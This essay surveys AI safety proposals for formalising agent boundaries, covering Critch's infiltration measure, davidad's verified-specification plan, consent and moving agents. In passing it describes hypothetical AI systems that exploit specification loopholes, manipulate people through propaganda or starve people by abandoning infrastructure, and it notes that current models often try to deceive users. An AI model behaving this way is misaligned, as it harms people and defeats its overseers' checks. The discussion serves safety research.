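# Agent boundaries for AI safety: learned from data or written by hand?

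## What an agent boundary is and what a specification of one must do

In AI safety, an agent boundary is the part of the world that approximately separates the inside of an agent from everything outside it. A cell's boundary is its membrane, and a person's includes the skin and the senses. Some researchers want to use such boundaries to limit what a powerful AI system may do. The system could pursue its task by any plan that does not violate the boundaries of people, and perhaps those of animals or institutions. It would need a boundary specification, which is a rule that determines which things have boundaries, where these lie and which ways of crossing them count as violations. People could write the specification by hand, a learning algorithm could fit it to data, or a learning algorithm could produce a draft that a formal method then checks. The literature on agent boundaries is mostly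 theory and forum discussion, much of it from 2022 to 2024, and it has clarified these options more than it has settled which to choose.

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch set out the idea in a series of posts in 2022. Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects his everyday examples. A cell membrane separates the inside of a cell from its surroundings, and skin does the same for a body. A fence separates a family's yard from the neighbours, a firewall separates a local network from the rest of the internet, and a national border separates a state from other states. In each case, one side influences the other mostly through a limited set of channels. The separation need not be a surface in space, since machines on either side of a firewall may be in the same room.

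*“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone* (2023) distinguishes the technical sense of "boundary" from requirements that somebody enforces on others, as when people "set boundaries" in ordinary speech. If a woman asks her colleagues not to phone after nine, a call at ten breaks her rule but leaves her boundary in Critch's sense intact, because the call reaches her through her ears, as sound ordinarily does.

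A crossing is any passage through a boundary, and a violation is a crossing that the specification forbids. Surgery with consent is a crossing but not a violation, because the patient has agreed to let the surgeon's blade pass through their skin. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes under the name davidad, uses this example in the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), where he points out that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the blade and leave the tumour in place.

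### Critch's definition

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its interior causally from the rest of the world. The boundary divides into features that carry influence outward and features that carry it inward. The boundary and interior together make decisions that maintain these properties.

To make the definition precise, Critch divides the state of the world at each moment into four variables. E is the environment. P, the passive boundary, contains the boundary features that the environment mostly controls, which can be read as the agent's perceptions. A, the active boundary, contains the features that the interior mostly controls, which can be read as the agent's actions. V is the interior, which Critch calls the viscera. Together, the four variables cover the whole world in full detail, without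 overlap.

Lakin, in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), uses a lamp to illustrate inward influence. Light from the environment activates the eyes, which pass a signal to the brain, so the lamp has no direct effect on the brain. Outward influence likewise runs from thoughts through speech and movement to the world. When the separation is perfect, A and P form a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. Critch calls his boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket. It is approximate because real boundaries leak, and directed because perception and action are separate channels. Lakin's examples of leaks include viruses in the air, which affect a person in ways she cannot control, and the faint fields that her brain activity sends out.

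Critch measures the inward leak, which he calls infiltration, with mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another. With a prime to mark the next time step, infiltration at a given moment is

I( V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P )

The bar means "given", so the expression measures how much information the present environment carries about the agent's next interior and actions, beyond what the agent's present interior, actions and perceptions provide. The value is zero if everything that reaches the agent comes through its perceptions. The reverse quantity, exfiltration, measures the information in the agent's interior about the next perceptions and environment that does not pass through its actions. Lakin connects exfiltration with privacy and the absence of mind-reading.

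To see how the measure behaves, suppose an agent takes no actions and its interior holds a single bit. At each step the interior copies the bit that P shows, but with probability q the environment's bit E overwrites it. E is a fair coin, independent of P.

An observer who sees only P should expect the next interior to match it with probability 1 − q/2, since an overwriting coin agrees with P half the time anyway. Her remaining uncertainty is H(q/2) bits, where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about a coin that lands heads with probability x. An observer who also sees E has no uncertainty when E and P agree. When they differ, as they do half the time, she cannot tell whether the overwriting will happen, and her uncertainty is H(q), so on average it is H(q)/2. Infiltration is the gap between the two observers:

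H(q/2) − H(q)/2

Infiltration is 0.005 bits per step at q = 0.01, 0.052 bits at q = 0.1 and 0.31 bits at q = 0.5. At q = 1, the environment completely determines the interior and infiltration is one bit. For small q, infiltration is close to q/2.

On Critch's account, infiltration also measures how far an agent's behaviour fails to follow from what it perceives and thinks. He considers decision rules, which use V, A and P, but not the environment E, to give probabilities for the next V and A. He shows that such a rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. If error is measured as the extra bits of surprise compared with a predictor that also has access to E, the smallest average error any such rule can achieve at a step equals the infiltration at that step. In the coin example with q = 0.1, the best rule predicts a match with probability 0.95, and its error is 0.052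 bits.

But the formula involves several choices that a specification has to make. One is the probability distribution over histories of the world used to compute the mutual information. If the coin in the example always lands heads, seeing E tells an observer nothing new, so infiltration is zero for every value of q. This includes q = 1, where the environment writes the interior at each step and the agent's perceptions have no effect. An influence that never varies carries no information, even when it amounts to complete control. Detecting it requires considering what would have happened if the coin had landed tails.

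To combine the values at different moments, Critch allows an average, a discounted average or a maximum. A killing takes up very few of the moments in a long history, so an average may reduce its effect almost to nothing, while a maximum would not. None of the three weighs bits by importance, so a bit that decides whether someone lives counts as much as one that decides where a freckle forms.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant admired the post, but in the comments he doubts that dividing the boundary into A and P is natural, because some features may seem to be under the control of both sides or of neither. Critch answers that one could assign each feature by its Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide credit among contributors, here the interior and the environment. Garrabrant grants that this yields a clean partition by definition, but he is still unconvinced that it is a natural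 one. He also objects to how the formalism treats time. davidad partly agrees, calling its single clock for the whole world "clearly inadequate", and would rather use a partial order of causes and effects.

Agents that move are also a problem. When a grasshopper jumps, the pieces of matter and space that made up its boundary a moment ago no longer do. Abram Demski, another researcher in the field, once argued on such grounds that agent boundaries are not Markov blankets, but later withdrew his endorsement of the argument. A commenter on Lakin's explanation replied that a blanket can be any variable that makes inside and outside independent, and need not be a fixed set of locations, but had no full account of how to track a moving one. These objections show that a programmer could not yet carry out the instruction "use Critch's definition", though none of them refutes the idea.

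### What it means to pierce a boundary

davidad's own definition begins with prediction error and adds a cause. He gave it in January 2024, in a reply beneath Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. A boundary, he writes, divides up a causal model of the world, and that model is itself an abstraction from a more concrete physical one. To pierce the boundary is to cause the abstract model to predict worse than it otherwise would. The yardstick for "worse" is the best model that divides the world into the same variables but lets influence run across the boundary in any way at all.

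In this definition, the abstract model of a person might describe someone who sees, hears, decides and moves. Ordinary speech leaves that model as accurate as before, because hearing is one of its channels, whereas a noise loud enough to damage the ear changes her in ways the model does not describe. The comparison with a more permissive model excludes errors that arise only because people are partly unpredictable. If extra channels would not improve the prediction, the error is not a sign of a leak. The word "cause" limits the definition to the difference an action makes, so a system that merely withholds help does not pierce a boundary.

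In the coin example, an action that raises q from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the best abstract model's shortfall from 0.005 to 0.052 bits, so it pierces the boundary. The definition can also detect a piercing in the case of the coin that always lands heads, if we hold the abstract model fixed instead of refitting it afterward. A model in which the interior copies P will fail whenever P shows tails, whereas a model that lets E affect the interior will not. This makes the definition better than infiltration for testing particular actions, but somebody has to supply the abstract model of a normal person and the range of conditions in which it should hold. The definition also doesn't specify how large an increase in error should count, and davidad could give only tentative verdicts on some of the cases put to him, including advertising.

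### Why anyone would want boundaries in a specification

The alternative to protecting boundaries is to give an AI system a full account of what people value, but nobody has one. davidad hopes that preventing catastrophe takes far less. He set out this hope in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) as part of a wider plan. In that plan, people and AI services together build a world model, which predicts what follows from an action. The planning system uses this model to search for a policy. Before the policy is deployed, a verifier must prove that it satisfies a specification relative to the world model, or bound the probability that it does. AI heuristics may speed up the verifier, but the design prevents them from affecting whether its answer is correct.

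A verifier needs a formal specification, built from predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "this person's boundary is violated", or from numerical scores that serve the same purpose. davidad's deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions) is that a suitable specification exists. More precisely, it is that there is a set of features of finite stretches of the modelled future, each understandable to people, such that keeping them all near zero is feasible with technology within scientific reach and makes existential safety highly probable. The property he is looking for must be weaker than everything a fully informed humanity would endorse, or nobody could write it down, but at least strong enough to rule out killing everyone.

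His optimism rests largely on Critch and Garrabrant's work on boundaries. He also points to law, where he thinks increasingly formal definitions of definitely bad acts have done much to reduce them, without any agreement on what a good life is.

The two halves of the hypothesis are hard to satisfy together. A ban on every influence that bypasses people's perceptions would prevent a great deal of harm, but no plan could satisfy it, because every breath a person takes brings in air that carries viruses. A ban loose enough to permit ordinary life would need a new demonstration that it still rules out catastrophe. davidad allows for part of this difficulty in a footnote. For an initial period, while the system builds large-scale infrastructure, only the difference made by its own actions would count against it.

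Boundaries would be only one part of such a specification. According to an account of davidad's plan quoted in Lakin's compilation, the system could use boundaries to prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary. Someone could also starve without a boundary violation, so davidad adds a handful of positive goals, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere.

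A commenter on the compilation thinks that no finite list of prohibitions could ensure existential safety. He imagines an AI system that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone dies, though the system has crossed nobody's boundary. Lakin replies that if the system had agreed to support people, stopping would be a kind of theft. But this counts a broken promise as a boundary violation, which is far from a concept based on mutual information. The positive goals address the problem more directly, at least for as long as the verified plan runs, but relying on them means accepting the commenter's point that boundaries alone would not have been enough.

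Critch, by contrast, is interested in boundaries because he considers them more fundamental than preferences and better suited to a working relationship between humanity and AI. Preferences vary from one creature to the next, but one can express a boundary in terms of information and causation, concepts that very different minds could share. He therefore expects norms of respect for boundaries to emerge in many colonies of living systems. He calls this speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem to find.

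In March 2024 davidad marked his post as largely outdated and referred readers to *Safeguarded AI*, the research programme he then led at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has since changed leadership and no longer pursues its second technical area as first planned. Nora Ammann wrote its current thesis, *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis v2.0*. The programme's core mission is still to develop a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI, and the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Engineers in those fields already draw the boundaries of the things they protect, which is much easier than drawing the boundary of a person.

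### The three jobs of a specification

In the surgery example, an AI system controls the instruments. Its specification must determine which entities have boundaries, including the patient, the surgeon, and perhaps the hospital. It must also determine where each boundary lies, for example whether a pacemaker is part of the patient's interior. Finally, it must distinguish permitted crossings, such as the incision, from prohibited ones, such as a slip of the blade into an artery.

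Critch's formula helps mainly with placing a boundary. It takes a proposed division of the world into E, P, A and V and scores how well that division separates inside from outside. Many divisions will score well, including those around the patient's cells, her family and her country, so a low infiltration score does not single out the boundaries that deserve protection. davidad chooses those on moral grounds, and he includes humans first of all, animals and plants to some degree, and maybe nations and institutions. Even a human's boundary is not always easy to identify. One commenter on Critch's post asks how the theory should treat a child, who has no boundary before conception and acquires one gradually over years, or a dying person, whose agency fades.

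To judge whether a boundary crossing is a violation, a specification must also account for consent. Critch describes two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, which open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex's actions leave Bailey's decision process running, and that process leads Bailey to open up, Alex crosses the boundary without violating it. But a cell also opens its gates to some viruses, much as it does to nutrients, and a commenter on Lakin's post could not see how to tell the two apart without referring to the cell's preferences. If the commenter is right, the specification needs preferences after all, which the theory was meant to do without. Lakin holds that consent settles the case of surgery but does not always cancel a violation, so a specification would also need conditions on when consent counts.

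A boundary specification is hand-written if people state its terms and conditions explicitly, and learned if a learning algorithm has fitted all or part of it to data. Each of the three jobs can be done either way, which gives eight combinations, only one of them hand-written throughout. For example, engineers might train a classifier to find people in camera images, then apply a hand-written rule on consent to the people it finds. Or they might list the protected people by name and use causal discovery, the statistical search for cause and effect, to place the boundaries. Lakin suggests causal discovery as a way to detect Markov blankets. davidad prefers to have humans help build the world model's vocabulary, and he leaves open whether the notion of a boundary should be part of that vocabulary from the start or added afterwards.

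The jobs also depend on one another. Even the best rule on consent does not protect a patient whom the classifier fails to recognise as a person, and a correct list of people is of little use if the specification puts their boundaries in the wrong place. An argument for writing the rules for the third job by hand therefore does not show that the whole specification is hand-written in any sense that matters for safety.

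Two hazards affect the choice at each of these points. The first is Goodhart pressure, the tendency of search to select cases where a measure does not match what it stands for. It arises whenever an optimiser, a system that searches many plans for one that scores highly on its objective, works under a slightly wrong specification. The coin that always lands heads is a small example. A search that penalises measured infiltration will rank total, perfectly predictable control of a person above a small random disturbance, although nobody who wrote the formula wanted that ranking.

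The other is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. A classifier trained on pictures of adults standing in daylight may have to find people under rubble, or under surgical drapes with only a square of skin showing. A written rule has no training data, but it can have a similar problem because its author had only certain cases in mind.

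## The case for writing the boundary by hand

The main argument for writing the boundary by hand is that testing can't cover every situation. davidad makes it in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), which lists ways an advanced AI system might cause a catastrophe and how his architecture would deal with each. A system can learn a goal that matches the intended one in every situation tested but differs from it elsewhere. He writes that this can happen whenever people have tested a property on only a subset of the state space, the set of all situations the system could be in. Further tests make the untested part smaller, but only an argument for a universally quantified statement, one that begins "for every state", can rule out failures there.

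Suppose a warehouse robot completes 10,000 simulated shifts without striking anyone. If its engineers sampled those shifts at random from the kind it will work, they can be 95% confident that it strikes someone in fewer than about 3 shifts in 10,000. This figure does not apply to other kinds of shift, such as one during a power cut. But suppose the robot's arm reaches 60 centimetres from a fixed base, and a railing keeps workers at least 80 centimetres from that base. The arm then cannot come within 20 centimetres (80 minus 60) of anyone behind the railing, whatever position it takes or commands it receives. The engineers can prove this because somebody stated what the arm is, where the workers can be and what must not happen.

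davidad does not expect proofs this clean about the world at large. Nobody will have enough information to prove that no unlucky coincidence leads to a catastrophe, which is why his plan also accepts a bound on the probability. As evidence that universal arguments are possible for learned systems too, he points to VNN-COMP, a competition for tools that prove properties of neural networks. Such a tool might prove that a classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given photograph. People write the statement, but its subject is a learned classifier. So the need for a universal argument shows that somebody must write a statement down, and leaves open whether people must also write out everything the statement refers to.

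His other reason is that a superintelligent system's plan may be too complicated for anyone to check. If people grade plans by how good the consequences look, the search will favour plans that look good. davidad would have people audit the specification and the vocabulary of the world model, and leave the verifier to check the plan. He notes that requirements and scientific principles are generally much simpler than engineering blueprints. Human reactions to simulated outcomes would still help reveal safety properties that the drafters forgot, but the planner would never optimise for those reactions.

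The specification also has to cover moral questions. In the comments, Wei Dai raises the prospect of AI-powered propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane, and asks how anyone could recognise it without first specifying human values or working out what good philosophical reasoning is. davidad answers that his design accepts only one kind of argument from a superintelligent system, that a proposed policy satisfies the given specification in the given model of the world. People settle the normative questions earlier, while they draft the specification, with help only from AI systems that are not smarter than humans. An advantage of writing the specification down is that if two drafters disagree about consent, they can find the clause they disagree about and amend it.

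People who write the boundary by hand would still rely on learned parts. davidad accepts that even the absence of a catastrophe is hard to specify, because it is difficult to connect human concepts with the physical mechanisms through which an AI system acts. When a commenter doubted that anyone could check a model with so many states, davidad agreed that the verifier would have to group them into a finite number of cells, and he imagined these groupings would be "mostly if not entirely learned". He thinks the resulting bounds can still be sound. For each cell, the verifier can keep an interval that contains the risk at every point in the cell, and use the highest value. If a badly chosen cell groups points with collision risks from 0.001 to 0.04, the verifier uses 0.04, which makes it less useful because it may reject a safe plan. An error in a learned predicate for "person" can instead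 make the verifier miss a danger, because the proof can succeed without accounting for the risk to someone the predicate fails to recognize.

An explicit definition appeals to Critch because very different minds could share it. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he says this makes boundaries especially suited to bargaining. Two observers can both count the bits that pass between variables, whereas preferences show only indirectly in behaviour. He cites the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, as a precedent for codifying respect for autonomy. He reads it as a set of rules for how science, a highly intelligent nonhuman institution, must treat human beings.

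But two observers will count the same number of bits only if they start from the same variables and probability distribution. Suppose a ministry secretly edits the calendar on a woman's phone. The edit infiltrates her if the phone is part of her interior, but if the phone is part of her environment, the edit reaches her through her eyes, like any other news. The ministry and its critics can disagree about where the phone belongs without either miscalculating. Committees also have to interpret the Belmont Report, which is written in ordinary language, so it supports written norms in general more than norms stated in bits. Lakin, a leading promoter of the idea, writes in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* that he does not want to treat the piercing of a boundary as necessarily objective.

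davidad has himself moved since 2023. In a dialogue of January 2026, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, he tells an interviewer who writes as Vals that natural language is the most effective way to tell a language model how to be, and better than writing reward specifications directly. He thinks that models trained on human literature have formed a pretty good idea of goodness, which a written description can then point to. Gabriel Alfour disputes this in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, from the same month. He holds that neither humans nor language models have discovered such a concept, and davidad grants that current models often try to deceive their users. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), davidad has also given up the premise that the world would coordinate to use AI only in safe ways.

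None of this answers the argument about untested states. He changed his mind because of how well recent models seem to understand people, and he says this evidence is so empirical that he cannot transfer it to others. He still wants formal verification to catch the errors and deceptions that remain.

### Seven disputed cases

A commenter on Lakin's post asked davidad whether each of seven actions would pierce a person's boundary. He answered using his own definition, which says that an action pierces the boundary if it makes the abstract model of the person predict less accurately.

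| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | davidad's ground |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting her by speaking | Probably not | Speech uses the senses in the usual way |
| Destroying all her food sources | Almost surely not | Separate goals have to cover food |
| Withholding a cure while she is dying | Definitely not | Omitting a benefit is not a counterfactual impact |
| Encasing her house in concrete with her inside | Probably | People can typically walk to nearby streets |
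| Giving her food she would have bought anyway | Probably not | She has the typical control over whether to accept |
| Offering a bad trade that an advertisement has primed her to take | Definitely not | The trader did not corrupt her tendencies |
| Showing her the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether its effect is typical of human interaction |

The cases of the food, the cure and the trade can be decided without statistics, though the verdicts may be unwelcome. Lakin would protect food by extending the boundary to property. One reader replied that his own food sources belong to a farmer, so the extension protects him only as long as the farmer wants to keep the crop. Another reader asked whether withholding a cure is still permissible if the disease is about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent that. Davidad's definition is explicit enough to give a clear answer,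 though a hospital could not work by it. Withholding the cure is permissible because the disease would do its damage whether or not the AI system existed.

The other four answers appeal to what is usual. Speech is harmless while it stays within the model's "operating conditions", gifts must stay within them too, and the concrete and advertisement cases depend on what is typical. An author cannot work out these conditions by reflection alone. The rule "A sound pierces the boundary if it is louder than 99.9% of the sounds people hear" is only partly hand-written, because somebody must estimate its threshold from data. The estimate depends on which people are sampled, since normal noise in a foundry would be extraordinary in a library. It also depends on the period. If engineers update it every year, a slow enough rise in noise will never count as a violation. For sound, an author could instead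 use the level that damages the ear, which davidad also mentions, but advertising has no comparable threshold.

The case of the concrete shows how a rule about typical people treats atypical ones. davidad adds that if someone is already effectively imprisoned, more concrete causes no further prediction error. By the same reasoning, a bedridden woman has less protection than her neighbour, because a model that expects her to stay at home still predicts her position correctly after the concrete sets. A drafter could write "nobody may block the exits of an occupied house", which handles the case better than the general definition does. But a specification made of such rules is a list of particular prohibitions, and boundaries were supposed to make that list unnecessary.

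davidad calls persuasion "a weak point" of the whole concept. If an advertisement works in a way that the model of ordinary human interaction already describes, it uses a permitted channel, and yet he considers the existing patterns in advertising "already pretty bad". He suggests two additional criteria. One is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. Human-level AI systems in a sandbox would examine each proposed action and reject any that they could interpret as a meaningful message. Under this rule, a system that ran the water supply could not warn anyone that the water was unsafe, and enforcement would depend on learned judgments about what a message is. The other is a criterion for deception from a writer called Mariven. It requires a model of people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which davidad says is certainly not entirely accurate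 as science.

As a further defence, *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes a specification that penalises a plan for making the world diverge from the course it would take if no powerful AI system acted. The world model would also leave human behaviour largely open, without assigning probabilities to it. A planner that cannot predict how people will react has no reliable way to steer them, so its best way to limit the divergence is to leave them alone. Dai asked how to define divergence so that a system could carry out large tasks, with all their side effects on the future, but could not spread propaganda. As with advertising, a drafter still has to say which influences on people count.

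### Too narrow or too wide

Another comment on Lakin's post turns such cases into a general objection. The commenter suspects that any definition of a boundary either leaves easy ways to torture or destroy the agent without piercing the boundary, or becomes unworkable once other agents have similar boundaries, or both. For example, a man could make himself safe by declaring that his boundary is the entire U.S. state he lives in. Other people would then have to pierce it every day, and some notion of implied consent, rather than the boundary, would decide which piercings were acceptable. The commenter concludes that no reasonably precise definition can both be useful for analysis and come close to guaranteeing safety.

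Others gave examples of harm that a narrow boundary permits, such as killing someone's family. In the most elaborate example, Bob wants to hurt Steve, whom he remembers well. Bob creates minds that Steve would care about and hurts them without telling him, so nothing inside Steve's boundary changes. These examples are much weaker objections if the specification protects more than one person. Killing Steve's family violates the boundaries of his family, and Bob's scheme violates those of the minds he creates, unless the drafters left such minds out. It is harder to answer the commenter's deeper worry that if a clever AI system already wants to hurt Steve, patching every loophole humans can find may not help him, because the system can find others.

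Wide definitions cause trouble even when applied to things much smaller than a state. One reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asks how much of a toxin a person may give another before it becomes a violation. People breathe out carbon dioxide near each other, and a host may serve a little alcohol, but a large amount can kill. The reader could not think of a single compelling rule. *Benign Boundary Violations* finds similar variety in everyday limits, where someone may be happy for a friend to throw a crumpled note at them in play, but not a water balloon in the face. A rule against both would forbid play that friends enjoy, and a rule that allowed only the note would have to depend on the people involved.

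One participant replied that the dilemma was a claim about every possible definition and had been offered without proof. A conjecture from later in the same discussion might supply part of a proof. It says that a randomly chosen property of the boundary that does not refer to the interior will very probably either let an adversary damage the interior or constrain so much that it damages what the agent wants. Even if someone proves this, the result would not rule out a deliberately chosen property, and nobody proposes to choose one at random.

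The better reply is to stop asking boundaries for a guarantee of safety. Lakin claims only that they capture a good chunk of it, and davidad agrees that a specification needs other parts. An early sketch of his, which *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* reproduces from 2022, shows how the parts might fit together. It describes a "night watchman", an AI system that ensures a baseline of security for its citizens and does nothing more. In symbols, its score would be

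U = min over all citizens i of min( bᵢ , rᵢ )

Here bᵢ is zero if nobody violates citizen i's boundary and negative otherwise, while rᵢ is zero if she has baseline access to natural resources and negative if she has less. Destroying someone's food now lowers the score through rᵢ, even though it leaves bᵢ at zero. Because the score is a minimum over citizens, good outcomes for others cannot offset harm to one citizen.

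The formula also has a flaw. If one citizen has suffered a violation of −5 that nobody can undo, the system incurs no penalty for violating everyone else's boundary down to −5. Ranking outcomes by the worst-off citizen, then by the next worst-off, and so on, would fix this. This is a small point in favour of written specifications, because a person can find the fault in a single line and correct it. Putting bᵢ and rᵢ on a common scale is much harder. Somebody has to decide how many days of thirst equal a broken arm, and the theory of boundaries doesn't help with that.

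Drafters can draw on existing philosophy. William D'Alessandro points out that philosophers have discussed closely related ideas since at least Robert Nozick in the 1970s, under the name of patient-centred deontology, which grounds duties in the rights of the person acted upon. He also recommends the literature on republicanism, which distinguishes non-interference from non-domination. A person is dominated if another party has unchecked power to interfere with her, even if it never does. A night watchman with unchecked power to encase any house in concrete keeps every bᵢ at zero if it never uses that power. Its citizens count as free if the drafters wrote down non-interference, but not if they wrote down non-domination.

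### Consent and boundary protocols

The same incision can be treatment or assault, depending on what happened before it. A specification that scores only the final outcome cannot distinguish them. davidad wants the specification to score entire trajectories, including the system's actions, because otherwise the ends may always justify the means. He plans to use an existing formal language for describing the order of events. A drafter can use such a language to express "no incision before the patient consents, and none after she withdraws consent", and a verifier can check a plan against that rule. The rule is short and open to debate, but its reliability depends on how well the model's predicates capture "incision" and "consent".

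As Lakin and davidad understand him, Critch goes further and is looking for "boundary protocols", rules for opening and crossing boundaries that would make cooperation with other agents safe for anyone who followed them. In a discussion under *Acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that some kind of boundary-setting has to determine whether, how and how much beings merge. He takes this as a reason to consider handling boundaries more fundamental than handling utilities.

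davidad says that such protocols, if they worked out, would be strictly superior to his own version. His version tells an AI system only what to prevent, whereas a protocol would also tell it when to let a surgeon proceed. Protocols would also suit his wider purpose, which is to formalise rules against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. For the last of these, he suggests using boundaries to identify the humans in a world and then defining a cooperative game in which they count as players. They would keep that status even if the AI system could model their insides well enough to treat them as part of the scenery.

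The mathematics is missing. In February 2024, davidad wrote that he did not see how to fill in the details and hoped Critch could indicate how at an upcoming workshop. The closest thing to a formal condition is in Critch's paramecium example, which requires that the other party's decision process keep running and lead it to open up.

Surgery under general anaesthetic fails this condition as it stands, because the anaesthetic stops the patient's decision process before the first cut. A protocol would therefore have to refer to an earlier decision and specify how long that decision lasts, whether permission to remove a tumour covers a second one that the surgeon finds, and who decides if the patient cannot. Hospitals have written answers to all of these questions, so the task is not hopeless, but their answers are in ordinary language and rely on trained people to apply them.

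Philosophers also disagree about whether consent is an inner attitude or an act of communication. A verifier can detect an act, such as a signature, far more easily than a state of mind. But people sign under pressure, and a rule that looked for the attitude instead would need a good model of the agent's interior, which boundaries were meant to spare us from modelling. Persuasion is also hard to classify, because a skilful advertisement leaves its target's decision process running throughout, and she lets the influence in herself.

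### Boundaries that move

All of these rules depend on a specification that can identify where a person's boundary is at each moment. If it were sound, Abram Demski's argument about moving agents, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat, would show that Markov blankets cannot do this. The argument represents the world as a causal graph, in which each node might stand for a small region of space at one moment and arrows show what affects what. A Markov blanket is a set of nodes that separates the nodes inside it from those outside.

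If an agent sits still or follows a predictable path, one can choose the set of nodes in advance. But nearly everything we would call an agent changes direction in response to its surroundings. A set large enough to cover every place a grasshopper might land also includes much that is not the grasshopper, and a smaller set misses the grasshopper in some histories. Choosing the set after seeing where it lands does not help, because statistical independence is a property of the model before anyone learns the values of its variables. Once all the values are known, any set of nodes is trivially a blanket. One could instead build a graph with a node that represents the grasshopper wherever it goes, but whoever built it would already have identified the grasshopper and would not need a Markov blanket to find it.

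Demski withdrew the argument after a reply from John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents. Wentworth pointed out that a blanket can be any suitable function of the world's state and need not be a set of nodes. Demski then added a note to his post saying that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate neatly to the causal model. Critch's definition already has the more general form, since *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines all four of its variables as maps from the full state of the world.

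A world with two cells is enough to show the difference. Each cell holds a bit, and the bits are independent fair coins. The grasshopper sits in one of the cells, and the bit there is its interior. At each step there is an even chance of a flash, which comes without warning and makes the grasshopper jump to the other cell, so that the two bits trade places. Suppose we define the interior as "the bit in the left cell". Half the time, its next value comes from the other cell, and infiltration is

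H(1/4) − H(1/2)/2 ≈ 0.31 bits per step

This is the same value as in the earlier coin example at q = 0.5. If we now define the interior as "the bit in whichever cell holds the grasshopper", that bit never changes, and infiltration is zero. The definition stays fixed while the cell it refers to changes, which is what Wentworth's reply requires.

The example includes the grasshopper's position in the state of the world, but in a physical model, somebody has to compute that position from the arrangement of matter. Wentworth grants that the simplest version of the theory is missing a piece about where the agent is. Demski raises another problem, which is that Critch's perceptions and actions need a causal direction, but an arbitrary function of the world's state may not have causes and effects in any useful sense.

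One commenter suggests a remedy from the study of causal abstraction, requiring a map that respects interventions from the detailed model to a simpler causal one. Changing something in the detailed model and then translating the result should give the same outcome as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the simpler model. davidad's definition of piercing also relies on an abstract model, so it seems to need such a map. The requirement gives a test for a proposed map, but no procedure for finding one.

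The moving-agent argument does not refute boundaries, but it does show that the variables in a written specification must be functions of the world's state, and somebody has to find those functions. For computers, engineers often know them already. Lakin's post suggests protecting critical infrastructure by giving encryption keys only to the processes that need to read or write a particular resource, such as a region of memory. Whoever allocates the memory also determines where its boundary lies. But nobody knows how to write the function that picks out a person's skin from an arrangement of atoms as she walks through a crowd. In practice, a program that tracks people would have to stand in for that function, and engineers today would train that program on data.

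## The case for learning the boundary from data

The rest of the specification, like finding a person in a crowd, could be learned from data. People recognise other agents and notice when someone trespasses on them, without having defined "agent" or "trespass". A small child knows that she may take a biscuit from the plate but not from her brother's hand, years before she can state a rule that separates the two cases.

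A learning algorithm can also account for exceptions that no author would list. Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts determine whether a touch is acceptable, such as whether the two people know each other, whether one is a nurse on duty and whether the other is awake. These facts can combine in over a million ways. An author would write a few general clauses and hope that they give the right verdict in the combinations she never considered. A learning algorithm is also trained on only a small fraction of the combinations, but it can fit a rule with far more exceptions than a person could keep in mind, and engineers can correct it by adding examples. Even writing the rule by hand requires data, since several of davidad's verdicts depended on what is typical.

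The proposal covers two learning problems that need different data. The first is finding where a boundary lies. This depends on the system's dynamics (which variables influence which), so a sufficiently detailed recording might reveal it. The second is judging which crossings are wrong, and for this a learner needs human judgements. For example, a recording of surgery may include the patient's signature on a consent form, but it doesn't show whether her consent makes the cut acceptable. Success at finding boundaries is therefore not evidence that a learner can judge crossings.

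### Concepts that two learners can share

The first problem may be solvable if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. This hypothesis says that the structure of the world favours certain summaries of it, so very different minds come to use the same concepts. If "person" is such a concept, an AI system that learns to predict the world will acquire it in the process, and the people who write the specification only have to point to it.

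John Wentworth, who answered the moving-agent argument, and David Lorell have worked out part of the mathematics. Their paper *Natural Latents* (2025) first gives reasons to believe that concepts converge. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Neural networks contain what appear to be representations of human concepts, and engineers can merge separately trained networks with some success. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) is more cautious. It describes the extent of convergence as unclear, although most results show some convergence, some of the time, in models trained for similar tasks.

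Wentworth and Lorell ask when convergence is guaranteed. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains those predictions with a latent variable, a quantity that the model posits and nobody observes directly. Alice wants to be sure that her latent, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he happens to use. The only restriction on either latent is mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known:

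P( X₁, X₂ | Λ ) = P( X₁ | Λ ) · P( X₂ | Λ )

The theorem says that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observable on its own is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁( X₁ ) = f₂( X₂ )

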